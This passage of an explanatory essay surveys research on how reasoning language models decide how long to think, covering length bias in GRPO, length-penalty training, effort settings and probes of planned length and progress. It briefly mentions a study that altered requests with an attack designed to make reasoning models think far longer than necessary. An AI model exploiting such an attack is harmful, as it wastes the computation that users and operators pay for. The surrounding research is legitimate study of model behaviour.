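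DeepSeek's developers interpret the growth in answer length as the model learning to solve problems by taking more time. But they had also tried smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, whose answers grew longer too. Those answers became repetitive, and accuracy on AIME did not improve meaningfully, so something other than the benefit of thinking must be able to lengthen answers.

### Growth that brings no benefit

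Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced part of the growth to a detail of GRPO, which divides each answer's contribution to the loss by the number of tokens in the answer. Take a question that the model gets right half the time, so that the advantages are +1 and −1. The table shows how strongly training pushes on each token:

| Answer | With division by length | Without it |
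|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.01 | −1 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −1 |
| Correct, 100 tokens | +0.01 | +1 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +0.001 | +1 |

With the division, training discourages each token of the long wrong answer only a tenth as strongly as each token of the short one. It therefore favours long answers among the wrong ones and short answers among the correct ones. Which effect is stronger depends on how often the model is right. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) points out that hard training questions produce more wrong answers, which pushes the model towards longer answers until it solves most of the questions. The formula alone could therefore lead a model to write more on hard questions, whether or not the extra writing helps. Someone who saw only the lengths could easily mistake this for good judgement.

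Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by the standard deviation from GRPO and called the new version Dr. GRPO. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with each method. Under both, answers got longer at first as the reward rose. When the reward levelled off, answers kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On test questions, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers than the one trained with GRPO, and its accuracy did not drop.

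The early growth remained after the correction, so it probably reflected some benefit from thinking longer, while much of the later growth looks like a side effect. But this model was tiny compared with R1-Zero, and DeepSeek's own failures suggest that small models gain less from long reasoning, so a smaller share of R1-Zero's growth may have been wasted.

Liu and colleagues also gave DeepSeek's base model 500 mathematics questions and found that some of its answers already contained phrases like "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened an existing behavior. After training, answers with such self-correction were not necessarily more accurate.

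Researchers disagree about how large the length bias is. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes its effect in GRPO as "not very significant", because correct and wrong answers roughly balance, and finds a stronger effect in a related method called GSPO. In a small test on 100 school mathematics questions, *R²PO* (2026) found that after 100 steps of GRPO, the average wrong answer had grown from 281 to 295 tokens, while the average correct one had stayed at 212. Liu and colleagues predicted this pattern, but a 5% change after 100 steps is weak evidence of what would happen in a run a hundred times longer.

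Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, agree that wrong answers drive length, but not because the penalty is divided by the number of tokens. A longer answer has a smaller penalty per token but more tokens, so the total in the table is the same for both wrong answers (100 × 0.01 = 1,000 × 0.001). In their explanation, penalizing a wrong answer lowers the probability of every token in it, including the one that ends it, so the model becomes less likely to stop at that point. Rewarding a correct answer makes it more likely to stop there.

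They also trained a small reasoning model with PPO, an older method, on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every answer received a reward of −0.5, and the answers grew longer as the loss fell. According to their analysis, under PPO's usual settings, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens has about a tenth of the average loss of a wrong answer of 100 tokens. More thinking had never produced a correct answer, so the model could not have learned to write longer answers because thinking more helped. This can't happen in GRPO on problems that the model always gets wrong, because all the advantages are zero.

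Reinforcement learning doesn't always lengthen a model's answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO shortened them until there was almost no reasoning left, apparently because brief answers already earned the reward. Making a model write more also doesn't necessarily improve its reasoning. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports that rewarding longer answers directly increased length substantially but hardly changed accuracy.

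The best evidence that models develop a general habit of thinking longer comes from *Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers selected questions that a model answered correctly every time at the start of training. The advantages on these questions were all zero, so neither the benefit of thinking nor the length bias could act on them directly, yet the answers still got longer. Words that express hesitation or checking became more common on both easy and hard problems, but more so on hard ones. The model had apparently learned on hard problems to keep checking its work, and the habit spread to problems it already answered correctly.

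Growth in response length can be more selective between kinds of task. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that writes judgements of other models' answers. Reinforcement learning lengthened its judgements most on reasoning tasks, where its accuracy also improved greatly. Its judgements grew very little on chat and became slightly shorter on safety questions. Mathematics problems look different from chat messages from the first line, so a model can probably learn to tell them apart more easily than it can learn to tell hard mathematics problems from easier ones.

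### How well length fits the problem

DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, thinks longer on harder mathematics problems. On 366 problems from 2024 competitions, it averaged 8,793 thinking tokens and solved 61.8%. It used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. It used fewer than 100 on sums like 1 + 1, but its developers had partly taught it to do so. Before reinforcement learning, they had another model write short solutions to trivial sums for R1 to learn from.

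They acknowledge that R1 still overthinks some simple questions. Wu and colleagues describe overthinking as restating the question, backtracking, and checking an answer the model already has, which rarely changes the result. *When to Think and When to Look* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in the Qwen3-VL models, which reason about images. In the two smaller models, turning thinking on roughly doubled the typical token count on easy questions, where it helped least.

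The opposite fault is underthinking, in which a model drops a promising approach before working it through. This can happen even in a very long trace, if the model keeps switching approaches and gives each one too little time. DeepSeek's developers say that R1's reasoning sometimes isn't thorough enough and can also get stuck on a wrong path. On AIME 2024, R1 solved 79.8% of problems in a single attempt, but at least one of 64 attempts succeeded on 90.0%. So on some problems, the model could find the solution but often pursued something else.

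Wrong answers are usually longer than correct ones. Fatemi and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter version of R1 wrote an average of 6,953 tokens when it solved an AIME problem and 14,576 when it failed. Most of the tokens went to failed attempts. Hard problems lead to both long traces and wrong answers, so this difference doesn't show that long thinking causes mistakes.

Some of that computation would have been more useful for making additional attempts. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), researchers made a model skip its thinking and write several short attempts at formal proofs, which a program could check. On one benchmark, the short attempts solved 36.4% of the problems using about 190,000 tokens in total, while full thinking solved 34.8% using about 744,000. The model could not have made this choice itself, because the researchers decided how many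 attempts to run.

A model that adjusted its thinking to the expected benefit would stop early on problems it couldn't solve, and one study seemed to show models doing this. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini on puzzles of increasing complexity. The models wrote more as the puzzles became more complex, up to a point. Beyond it, they failed and wrote less, although they were well below their token limits. The researchers interpret the decline as a sign of a basic limit on how these models reason.

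However, thinking less about a hopeless puzzle is correct under the value-of-computation rule. Some of these puzzles also require very long answers. In Towers of Hanoi, which involves moving a stack of discs between pegs, n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 discs take 1,023 moves and 15 take 32,767. At ten tokens per move, the full list for 15 discs would take more than 300,000 tokens. Stopping early would make sense if the answer can't fit. But a model could also have learned to reply briefly whenever a puzzle contains a large number, without estimating anything, and R1's training had no penalty on token use that would have taught it to save tokens.

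*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the experiments and found that a puzzle's size is a poor guide to its difficulty. The models solved River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs of travellers if a solution existed, but still struggled with Towers of Hanoi. Models that think less on larger puzzles are therefore not always thinking less on harder ones, and further search cannot help when a puzzle has no solution. *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (2025) tested a different puzzle, Tents, and found that thinking grew roughly in proportion to puzzle size as long as the models could solve the puzzles.

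Models don't generally seem to give up early on hard problems. *OckBench* (2025) compared nine settings of OpenAI's reasoning models and found that they used more tokens on problems with lower success rates. On problems they rarely solved, token use was often still high and varied widely. When models write less on puzzles like Towers of Hanoi, they may be responding to the puzzle's stated size.

### Comparison with human thinking time

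De Varda and colleagues claimed in 2025 that reasoning models write more on problems that take people longer to solve. The claim drew several published objections. They replied that the match between models and people needs explaining whatever its cause, and that a model's written reasoning can account for human effort even if it isn't a faithful record of how the model reasons.

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested whether people and reasoning models think longer about the same questions when asked for the most likely explanation for something. Question length correlated with human response time at 0.67, partly because longer questions take longer to read, so the researchers removed the effect of length before comparing people with models. Human response times still correlated clearly with the number of reasoning tokens used by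 OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B.

Such a match is good evidence that the models respond to something people also find difficult, not just to the length of the question. But people and models would also match if both slowed down at the same signs of difficulty without considering whether more time would help. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing the effort setting of two GPT-OSS models did not change how well they matched people. The setting apparently has little effect on which problems get relatively more thinking.

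### Training with a price on length

DeepSeek's developers suggested that the gap between easy and hard problems would widen if training took the token budget into account. Researchers have since tried many ways of doing this. L1, by Aggarwal and Welleck, rewards a model for keeping to a budget set by the user, so the model chooses only how to use it. AdaptThink, by Zhang and colleagues, trains a model to decide whether to think first or answer directly.

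Wu and colleagues compared several of these methods with their own, DOT. The table shows accuracy and average answer length for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. MATH-500 is much easier than AIME.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 30.0%, 15,498 tokens | 84.0%, 5,483 tokens |
| DeepScaleR (reinforcement learning, no length penalty) | 40.3%, 9,430 | 88.9%, 3,102 |
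| AdaptThink | 30.9%, 7,917 | 82.5%, 1,964 |
| DOT, 4,000-token training limit | 43.1%, 3,342 | 89.2%, 1,249 |
| DOT, 8,000-token training limit | 52.2%, 5,151 | 89.9%, 1,423 |

AdaptThink cut tokens by 64% on MATH-500 and by 49% on AIME. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the gap between the two sets was larger, with cuts of 50% and 21%. Both models saved more on MATH-500, the easier set, although their accuracy there fell by more than a percentage point. A model that skips thinking when it adds little would show this pattern, but so would a good difficulty detector, because the problems that the model can answer directly are the easy ones.

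DOT applies pressure only to questions that the model has already mastered. If all 32 sampled answers to a question are correct, DOT cuts off any that is longer than

average length + 3 × standard deviation

Suppose the average length is 1,000 tokens and the standard deviation is 200, so the cutoff is 1,600. A correct response of 1,900 tokens loses its last 300, which normally include the final answer, so it counts as wrong and training discourages it. DOT affected only about 0.5% of responses, yet the models became far more concise.

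The comparison exaggerates the effect of DOT's cutoff, because ordinary reinforcement learning also raised accuracy and shortened answers, as the DeepScaleR row shows. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) also warns that most methods train with a much lower limit on answer length than the original model had, which could shorten answers whatever the reward. DOT's results support this. Lowering the limit from 8,000 to 4,000 tokens shortened answers on AIME by another third and reduced accuracy by nine points. In a 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy on AIME was 72.4% before training, 73.2% after training with the higher limit, and 65.3% after training with the lower one.

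Still, models can think for less time without performing worse. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) scales down the reward for longer answers and reports that the resulting models often beat those trained with plain GRPO. It attributes this to shorter answers concentrating the training signal on the steps that mattered instead of spreading it over many tokens that contributed little.

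Several methods penalize length selectively. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards brevity only when every sampled answer is correct, as DOT does. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes two others that penalize length only in correct answers. This leaves a model the room it may need to explore on hard problems, but it also leaves long, hopeless attempts unpenalized.

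Unlike the selective methods, a uniform penalty on every token could teach a model to give up sooner on problems it can't solve. Suppose each token lowers the reward by 0.00002 and a model writes two wrong answers to such a problem, one with 2,000 tokens and one with 10,000. Their rewards are −0.04 and −0.20, so GRPO would favour the shorter one. Under the selective methods, both answers earn zero and neither has an advantage. Those methods train a model to be brief on easy problems, which amounts to better difficulty detection, but they don't train it to recognise when a hard problem is beyond it. However, a uniform penalty may also teach the model to abandon problems it would have solved with more practice.

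### What the model decides in deployed systems

Commercial models now combine learned choices with settings that people control. According to *Steering thinking*, in Anthropic's Claude documentation, Claude decides on each request whether to think and for how long. Developers can choose one of five effort levels, from low to max. At high, the default, Claude almost always thinks. At medium it may skip thinking on simple questions, and at max it always thinks, with no limit on depth. Developers can't set a budget for thinking, but they can set a hard cap on total output.

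Anthropic's system writes the effort level into the prompt, so Claude reads it along with the request. Requests in ordinary words also work, such as asking Claude to think hard before it responds. Most of the stopping networks discussed earlier had to be retrained for each new penalty on computation. Here the same weights receive different instructions about how much effort to use, which is one of the conditions for learning a flexible trade-off. However, Claude could follow these instructions fairly well just by learning a typical length for each level.

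Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that the effort level in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, affects how many files the model reads and how much it checks its work, as well as how much it thinks. According to Anthropic, the effort level shifts the baseline amount of work, and Claude still adjusts that amount to the problem.

OpenAI offers a similar setting for its reasoning models, with levels from "none" to "max", though not every model supports all of them. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, doesn't support "none", so developers can't turn its reasoning off. Within a level, the models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks, and the total can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. A separate "pro" mode uses more computation for each answer, at a higher price.

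In some systems, a router first chooses which model handles a request. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, GPT-5, released in 2025, sent each request to either a fast model or a deeper reasoning model, depending on the request's complexity and the tools it needed. In Google's Gemini models, the user sets a thinking level, and the lowest level minimizes delay and cost.

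| Decision | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|
| Fast model or reasoning model | The router in GPT-5, otherwise usually the user |
| Effort or thinking level | The user or developer, or a default |
| Maximum output | The developer |
| Whether to think on this request | Claude, at the levels that allow it to skip thinking |
| How long to think within a level | The model |

Only the last two rows can be evidence that a reasoning model allocates its own computation. If a router sends a greeting to a fast model and a proof to a slow one, the system has adapted, but neither model has adjusted its own computation. A study that reports only a chat product's response times would not show whether the router or the model had adapted.

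### Whether current models use the extra thinking well

*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that thinking accounted for a median of 94.7% of the cost across runs with reasoning turned on. When the researchers raised GPT-5.5 from high to extra-high effort on a set of graduate-level science questions, thinking's share of the cost rose from 76.7% to 85.5%. If the other costs stayed the same, spending on thinking rose by about 80%. Accuracy gains at the highest effort settings were small.

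More effort can also fail to help. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what people in a story believe. Higher effort made no significant difference to accuracy on the simpler benchmarks, and long thinking hurt performance on the most complex one. Raising the effort setting for these questions adds thinking that doesn't help, and the model doesn't fully correct for this by stopping early.

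*TuringSpace* (November 2026) compares more recent models on 125 interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. Across ten models at medium effort, those that averaged more thinking tended to solve fewer tasks, with a correlation of −0.75 between success and the logarithm of thinking tokens. Raising the effort level helped only some of the four models tested at every level. *TuringSpace* suggests that stronger models do better partly because they concentrate their thinking where it matters. It measures this by dividing each model's thinking on the hardest quarter of the tasks by its thinking on the easiest quarter.

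This ratio is a better measure than total length, but a model would also have a high ratio if it only detected difficulty. The ideal ratio depends on the model too. A strong model may solve the hardest tasks if it keeps thinking, so thinking about them for a long time is worthwhile. A weak model that would fail them anyway should give up quickly, which would give it a low ratio.

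## Whether the length of thinking is set before it begins

A reasoning model could set roughly how long to think as soon as it has read the question, or it could decide at each step whether to continue. Deciding step by step is better under the value-of-computation rule, because each step gives some information about whether another is worth taking. An early estimate could still help, just as it helps an exam-taker to guess that a question will take ten minutes. Two studies have looked for such an estimate in the activations of reasoning models and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

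### A signal at the start of thinking

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, argue that models plan the length of their thinking before they write any of it. They gave models MATH problems of five difficulty levels and recorded the activations at the marker that opens the reasoning trace. They then trained a linear probe to predict from these activations how many thinking tokens would follow. On problems not used to train the probe, its predictions correlated with the actual numbers at over 0.8, in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

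A probe could reach a correlation of 0.8 by detecting only each problem's difficulty level. Suppose traces average 1,000 tokens at level 1, 2,000 at level 2 and so on up to 5,000 at level 5, with a standard deviation of 1,000 within each level. Predicting the average for each problem's level would then give a correlation of 0.82.

To find out how the models represent this information, Sheng and colleagues used a subtraction. For each level i from 2 to 5, they computed

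r(i) = average of h over level-i questions − average of h over level-1 questions

where h is the activations at the opening marker in one layer. Averaging removes most of what is peculiar to single questions and leaves what differs between the levels. The four resulting vectors were almost parallel, with cosines of about 0.99 (1 would be exactly parallel), and they were longer for harder levels, roughly in proportion to the extra thinking those levels received. The models therefore seem to place questions along a single line from easy to hard. All four vectors subtract the same level-1 average, so anything odd about the easiest questions would make them look more alike than they are, but it wouldn't make them grow with difficulty.

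The researchers then steered the models along this line:

h′ = h + λr

Here r is the average of the four vectors, and λ ranged from −0.2 to 0.2. On mathematics problems, negative values of λ shortened the thinking and positive values lengthened it, while the answer stayed about the same length. This is good evidence that the direction is related to thinking in particular and doesn't just make the model wordier.

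Much of steering's effect on the length of thinking seems to come from changing the model's score for the marker that ends the thinking. Positive steering lowered this score and negative steering raised it, and both changed it much more than they changed the scores of random tokens or of the marker that ends the whole text. Scores are logarithmic, so lowering the marker's score by only 0.7 at every token roughly halves the chance of stopping and doubles the average length.

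Sheng and colleagues also changed the score directly, multiplying it by 0.8. The 7-billion-parameter model then thought for 11,309 tokens on average and got every problem in MATH-500 wrong. They conclude that the marker's score is a result of the plan and not its cause. I don't think the test can show that. If the score is normally around 30 when the model is ready to stop, multiplying by 0.8 lowers it by 6 and cuts the odds of stopping by a factor of about 400. A change that large would disrupt stopping just as much in a model with no plan.

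### What steering does to accuracy

With moderate positive steering, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50.4% to 55.0%. The model tried each of the 30 problems eight times, so it succeeded in 132 of 240 attempts instead of 121. All five models compared improved on AIME, by 1.3 to 5.8 percentage points, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The gains on MATH-500 were all below 0.7 points.

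Negative steering shortened the thinking on level-1 problems and on a general-knowledge test without lowering accuracy. So the models were thinking too long about easy questions and perhaps slightly too briefly about contest problems. They can tell harder problems from easier ones, but they don't match the length of their thinking well to how much it helps.

The direction was less dependable outside mathematics. These are results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

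| λ | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1,022 tokens, 5.7% correct | 886 tokens, 15.4% |
| −0.1 | 5,251, 22.3% | 3,910, 23.2% |
| 0 | 6,998, 33.9% | 6,366, 50.8% |
| +0.1 | 7,876, 40.2% | 5,927, 51.6% |
| +0.2 | 8,380, 40.3% | 5,137, 50.2% |

In the 14-billion-parameter model, positive steering made the thinking shorter. A GPQA score of 5.7% under strong negative steering suggests that such steering does more damage than just cutting the thinking short, since the questions normally have four options and guessing would score about 25%. On a test of predicting what a program will do, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 8.7% to 26.3% as its traces shrank from 4,682 tokens to 1,972. Sheng and colleagues found that when it wrote at length, it tended to forget the instructions or reach the token limit.

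The timing of the steering is a bigger problem for the claim about planning. The researchers added the vector in every layer and at every token of the trace. This shows that the direction influences length while the model is thinking, but not that the state at the opening marker fixes the length. They could have tested that by steering only at the opening marker. Later tokens can attend back to the marker, so a plan stored there should still have affected the length.

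### Twelve tasks and no reliable clock

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu and colleagues looked for early signs of how long a model would think on twelve tasks, including logic puzzles, mathematics and commonsense questions. Their probes, called Tele-Lens, are small networks that compress a token's activations to 256 numbers and use them to predict the next few tokens, the final answer or the total length of the thinking. They studied Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they trained by reinforcement learning on this kind of task. The smaller model's traces were short and regular, so their length should have been unusually easy to predict.

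Predictions of total length made at the beginning of the trace were unreliable on most tasks in both models. Parity and Subsum looked like exceptions. In Parity, the model determines whether a given digit, such as 2, occurs an even or odd number of times in a string of up to 100 digits. In Subsum, it finds the largest total it can make from a list of numbers without using two neighbours. In both tasks, the model works through the input item by item, so an input twice as long takes about twice as much thinking. A probe can therefore predict the length of thinking well from the length of the input alone.

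The Cycle task distinguishes between the two explanations. The model receives a shuffled list of links between points, which form either one big loop or two smaller ones, and must say whether a path connects two given points. It follows the links one at a time, so the length of its trace depends on how far apart the two points are. The number of links limits this distance but doesn't determine it, and the probes failed on this task.

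Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that models don't plan globally, but Cycle is a harsh test because the only way to find the length of the path is to follow it, which is the task itself. Even a perfectly strategic network would start with only a rough estimate of the length and stop when it reached the end of the path.

The final answer was equally hard to read in advance on these tasks. On Parity, the probe for the smaller model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51, about chance, when one digit was left to count, and 0.97 after the last digit. On Cycle, the answer became readable only once the model had traced a complete path or loop. But on commonsense and general-knowledge questions, the probes could often pick up a hint of the answer within the first few tokens. These hints were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it skipped thinking, so they look more like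 a first impression than the result of reasoning done in advance.

### How both findings can be right

MATH contains one broad kind of problem, sorted by difficulty, and a model can often estimate the difficulty from the wording. If that estimate raises or lowers the chance of stopping at each token, it will predict average length well across MATH. The model needs no target length or outline of the solution. On Cycle, every question looks alike and the difficulty depends on the links, so the model can't use the same mechanism because the wording doesn't reveal the difficulty.

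The probes were also trained differently. Sheng and colleagues trained theirs on one set of problems and only at the opening marker. Tele-Lens trained one probe per layer on all twelve tasks, using tokens from throughout the trace, so its probes could have missed a faint early signal that exists only within mathematics. The failure on Cycle is easier to trust than the weak results elsewhere because it has a clear explanation.

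If a model fixed the length of its thinking at the start, repeated attempts from the same point should end at about the same length. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, tested something close to this by letting models continue several times from the same partial trace. The continuations varied in length, so the same 2,000 tokens could be two-thirds of a 3,000-token trace or one-third of a 6,000-token one. The variation was smallest in the largest model tested, which has 4 billion parameters, so bigger models may settle on a length more firmly.

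Some differences in a model's activations between hard and easy problems also seem to develop only as the model writes. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, tracked how activations change during a trace. Trace length by itself alters these measurements, so the researchers first removed its effect. The changes still varied with difficulty, and on programming problems this variation was clearer in reasoning models than in comparable models without reasoning training. Linear probes on the prompt showed no such contrast between the two kinds of model.

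Steering along the difficulty direction proves that the direction influences how long the model thinks, but not that the model weighs the benefit of thinking against the computation it uses. One of Sheng and colleagues' experiments suggests that it doesn't. They altered 100 ordinary requests with an attack designed to make reasoning models think for much longer than necessary, and their probe predicted longer thinking for the altered versions. The early signal therefore rises even when the extra thinking is wasted, so it is more likely to be a forecast of how long the model will think than an estimate of how long it should.

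Imitation could explain why many of these models contain such a forecast. The R1-distilled models learned to predict traces that DeepSeek-R1 had already written, and this training rewarded them for predicting when R1 would stop. But QwQ-32B, whose developers used reinforcement learning, had a similar signal, so imitation can't be the whole explanation.

### Estimates of progress

A model that didn't fix the length of its thinking in advance could still track its progress. Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, trained a linear probe to predict each token's relative position in the trace, from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end. Its predictions were accurate enough to drive a progress bar. To test whether the model uses this estimate, they also pushed the activations towards "nearly finished". On a problem about seating eight people round a table, the edited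 model got the right answer in 806 tokens, while the unedited model kept expressing doubt and hadn't finished after 2,048.

The edit was made after all the attention layers, so it leaves the model's memory of earlier tokens untouched, but the model has almost no computation left in which to use the edited estimate. Adding a fixed vector this late in the network is nearly the same as raising the scores of some tokens and lowering the scores of others by fixed amounts. Making "wait" less likely and the end marker more likely would shorten thinking whether or not the model uses its estimate of its progress.

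The estimate may be less specific to each trace than it seems. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues divided traces into ten equal parts and trained probes to predict which part a token came from. The best probe for each model was right 30% to 36% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, but on traces longer than 16,000 tokens the probes were right only 13% to 25% of the time. The researchers warn that the probes may partly rely on the token's position and a typical trace length, which would work on average but fail on unusually long traces.

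*The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models* provides stronger evidence that models use a progress signal. Rufail, Huang and colleagues found activations in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models that trace one full turn of a spiral over a chain of reasoning. Disabling the attention heads most responsible for this pattern made the models write considerably more. This is a better test than adding a vector from outside, because it removes something the model computes for itself. They could also control the length by speeding the spiral up or slowing it down. But replacing the spiral with a perfectly regular one made the reasoning collapse, apparently because the same activations also carry information about numbers. Some of the extra length after disabling the heads could therefore come from disrupted reasoning that fails to finish.

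A reasoning model could track how close its solution is to completion without tracking how many tokens it has written. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary language models as lacking an internal representation of length, since they often miss a requested word count by a wide margin. Training models to count the words in their own outputs, along with a reward for hitting the target, substantially improved their accuracy.

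### Heads that cut thinking short

In *ThinkEdit*, Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) found a length direction by comparing finished traces. They collected traces of over 1,000 tokens and of under 100 tokens on school mathematics problems, averaged the activations over each group's written reasoning, and subtracted one average from the other. Because the activations come from the reasoning itself, this direction may partly capture the style of long traces, such as their hesitations and second attempts, and it can't show whether the model planned the length beforehand.

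Steering along this direction changed the length of thinking in three models. Shorter thinking lowered accuracy in all three. On the school problems, longer thinking raised accuracy by about 10 points in an 8-billion-parameter model but lowered it by about 10 points in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On harder problems, longer thinking gave no consistent benefit.

To find what pushes the models towards short thinking, Sun and colleagues measured how far each attention head's output pointed towards the "short" end:

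contribution = −(average output of the head) · v

where v is the length direction scaled to length 1. About 2% of the heads, mostly in the middle layers, contributed far more than the rest. The researchers removed the "short" component from those heads' output weights, which changed only 0.1% of the model's parameters. Accuracy rose by 2.4 points overall and by 5.4 points on the shortest traces.

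These heads act while the model writes, which is consistent with the model adjusting the length of its thinking as it goes. The gains also mean that the models sometimes stopped when more thinking would have been worthwhile. Their very short traces were wrong unusually often, though one might expect a model to be brief mainly on easy problems.

### Decisions that come before the thinking

If a model has already decided, further thinking can't improve the decision, so it has no value under the value-of-computation rule. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a simple decision, whether to call an external tool such as a search function or to reply without one. In all four combinations of two models and two benchmarks, a linear probe predicted the decision before the first thinking token with an AUROC above 0.90. AUROC is the probability that the probe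 scores a random example where the model calls a tool above a random example where it doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The signal weakened about 5% of the way into the trace, then recovered. The probe decoded the same decision from the activations at the end of the trace as at the start more than 80% of the time.

The thinking may still have changed the decision in the remaining cases, and it can also help the model fill in the details of a tool call. The model also may not have decided by the time the probe predicts its decision. If a user asks for the weather and a weather tool is available, anyone could predict the outcome from the request, and the probe may be detecting how well the tools fit the request.

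Steering provides stronger evidence that the signal affects decisions. At the highest strengths, it reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of steering, whereas a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one example, a user asked to hear "Baby Shark", but the only tool available was for setting the volume. The unsteered model explained that it couldn't play music, while the steered model noted the same problem but then justified setting the volume to 100 and did so.

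In most cases steering also made the trace longer, adding arguments for the imposed decision or attempts to resist it. This extra thinking came from a conflict the researchers created. Much of the added text only justified a worse choice, although it may often be sensible for a model to think for longer when its inclination clashes with the facts. As with the difficulty direction, the researchers kept steering while the model wrote, so the experiment doesn't isolate the state before thinking began.

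### Knowing the answer and carrying on

The most useful signal for stopping would be whether the current answer is right. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split reasoning traces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and used another model to extract and check the answer each piece had reached. They then trained probes to predict whether that answer was correct from the activations at the end of the piece.

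The probes reached an AUROC of about 0.7 or more on most combinations of model and task, and over 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME. They were also well calibrated, so answers rated 80% likely to be correct were correct about 80% of the time. Part of the signal was present before the answer, since in one model the probe was already about 65% accurate a tenth of the way into a piece, compared with 79% at the end.

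The signal doesn't carry over well between subjects. A probe trained on school mathematics scored 0.80 on the harder MATH problems but only 0.56 on logic puzzles. The probe may therefore rely on features of mathematical reasoning that correlate with success rather than on a general representation of correctness.

To test whether the model fully used this information, Zhang and colleagues stopped an 8-billion-parameter model as soon as the probe's confidence in an answer reached 85%. This saved 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A 90% threshold saved 19% with no change in accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers was less accurate, scoring about 82.5% compared with 87.4% for the probe at a similar number of tokens. Ni and colleagues' controller saved more tokens, partly because it also predicted whether a wrong answer was likely to become right.

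Other evidence also suggests that models often keep thinking after they could have stopped. *The Illusion of Thinking* reports that reasoning models often find the right solution to simple puzzles early and then explore wrong ones. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted traces on MATH-500 by length and found that the longest ones were a sign of struggling in DeepSeek-R1 and models trained on its outputs. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, however, the longest traces were almost as accurate as the rest, at 84.4%, and consisted largely of checking and rephrasing that neither helped nor hurt.

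Some questions don't need a thinking trace, and a probe can detect this from a model's first few tokens. Xu and colleagues let Qwen3-32B write five tokens of thinking, then made it answer immediately if a probe of its activations already predicted the final answer with high confidence. The model skipped the rest of its thinking on 16% of commonsense questions, 12% of general-knowledge questions and none of the Parity problems. Average accuracy across all twelve tasks fell by only 0.03 points. The model's activations therefore contained information about when thinking was unnecessary, but the model didn't use it to stop on its own.

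Zhang and colleagues conclude that models encode whether they are right but fail to use this information efficiently. Their experiment shows only that the model leaves some of the information unused. It may use the rest, and it could well be more likely to stop after a correct answer than after a wrong one. The model's training had also put little pressure on it to save tokens.

Editing the activations would show more than a stopping rule can about whether a model uses the signal. If researchers shifted the activations towards "this answer is correct" without changing the written reasoning, a model that uses the signal should stop sooner, while one that only contains it should keep checking. The edit would have to come early enough in the network for later layers to respond, or it would have the same weakness as the progress experiment.

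## Whether models can direct computation that does not appear in their words

A reasoning model gets more computation by writing more, and its trace gives some idea of what the extra tokens were for. But a transformer does just as much computation on a meaningless token. If a row of dots separates a question from its answer, the model runs all its layers on every dot, and the activations there can hold intermediate results that never appear in the text.

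### How an empty token adds computation

The model can use a filler dot's activations at later tokens through attention, like any other token's. Suppose a question asks for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Without filler, the model has to retrieve both numbers and add them within the last few tokens of the prompt. With ten dots before the answer, it can retrieve one number at some dots and the other number at others, then combine them at the answer token. The dots, like any intermediate tokens, add room for parallel work but don't allow a longer chain of internal steps.

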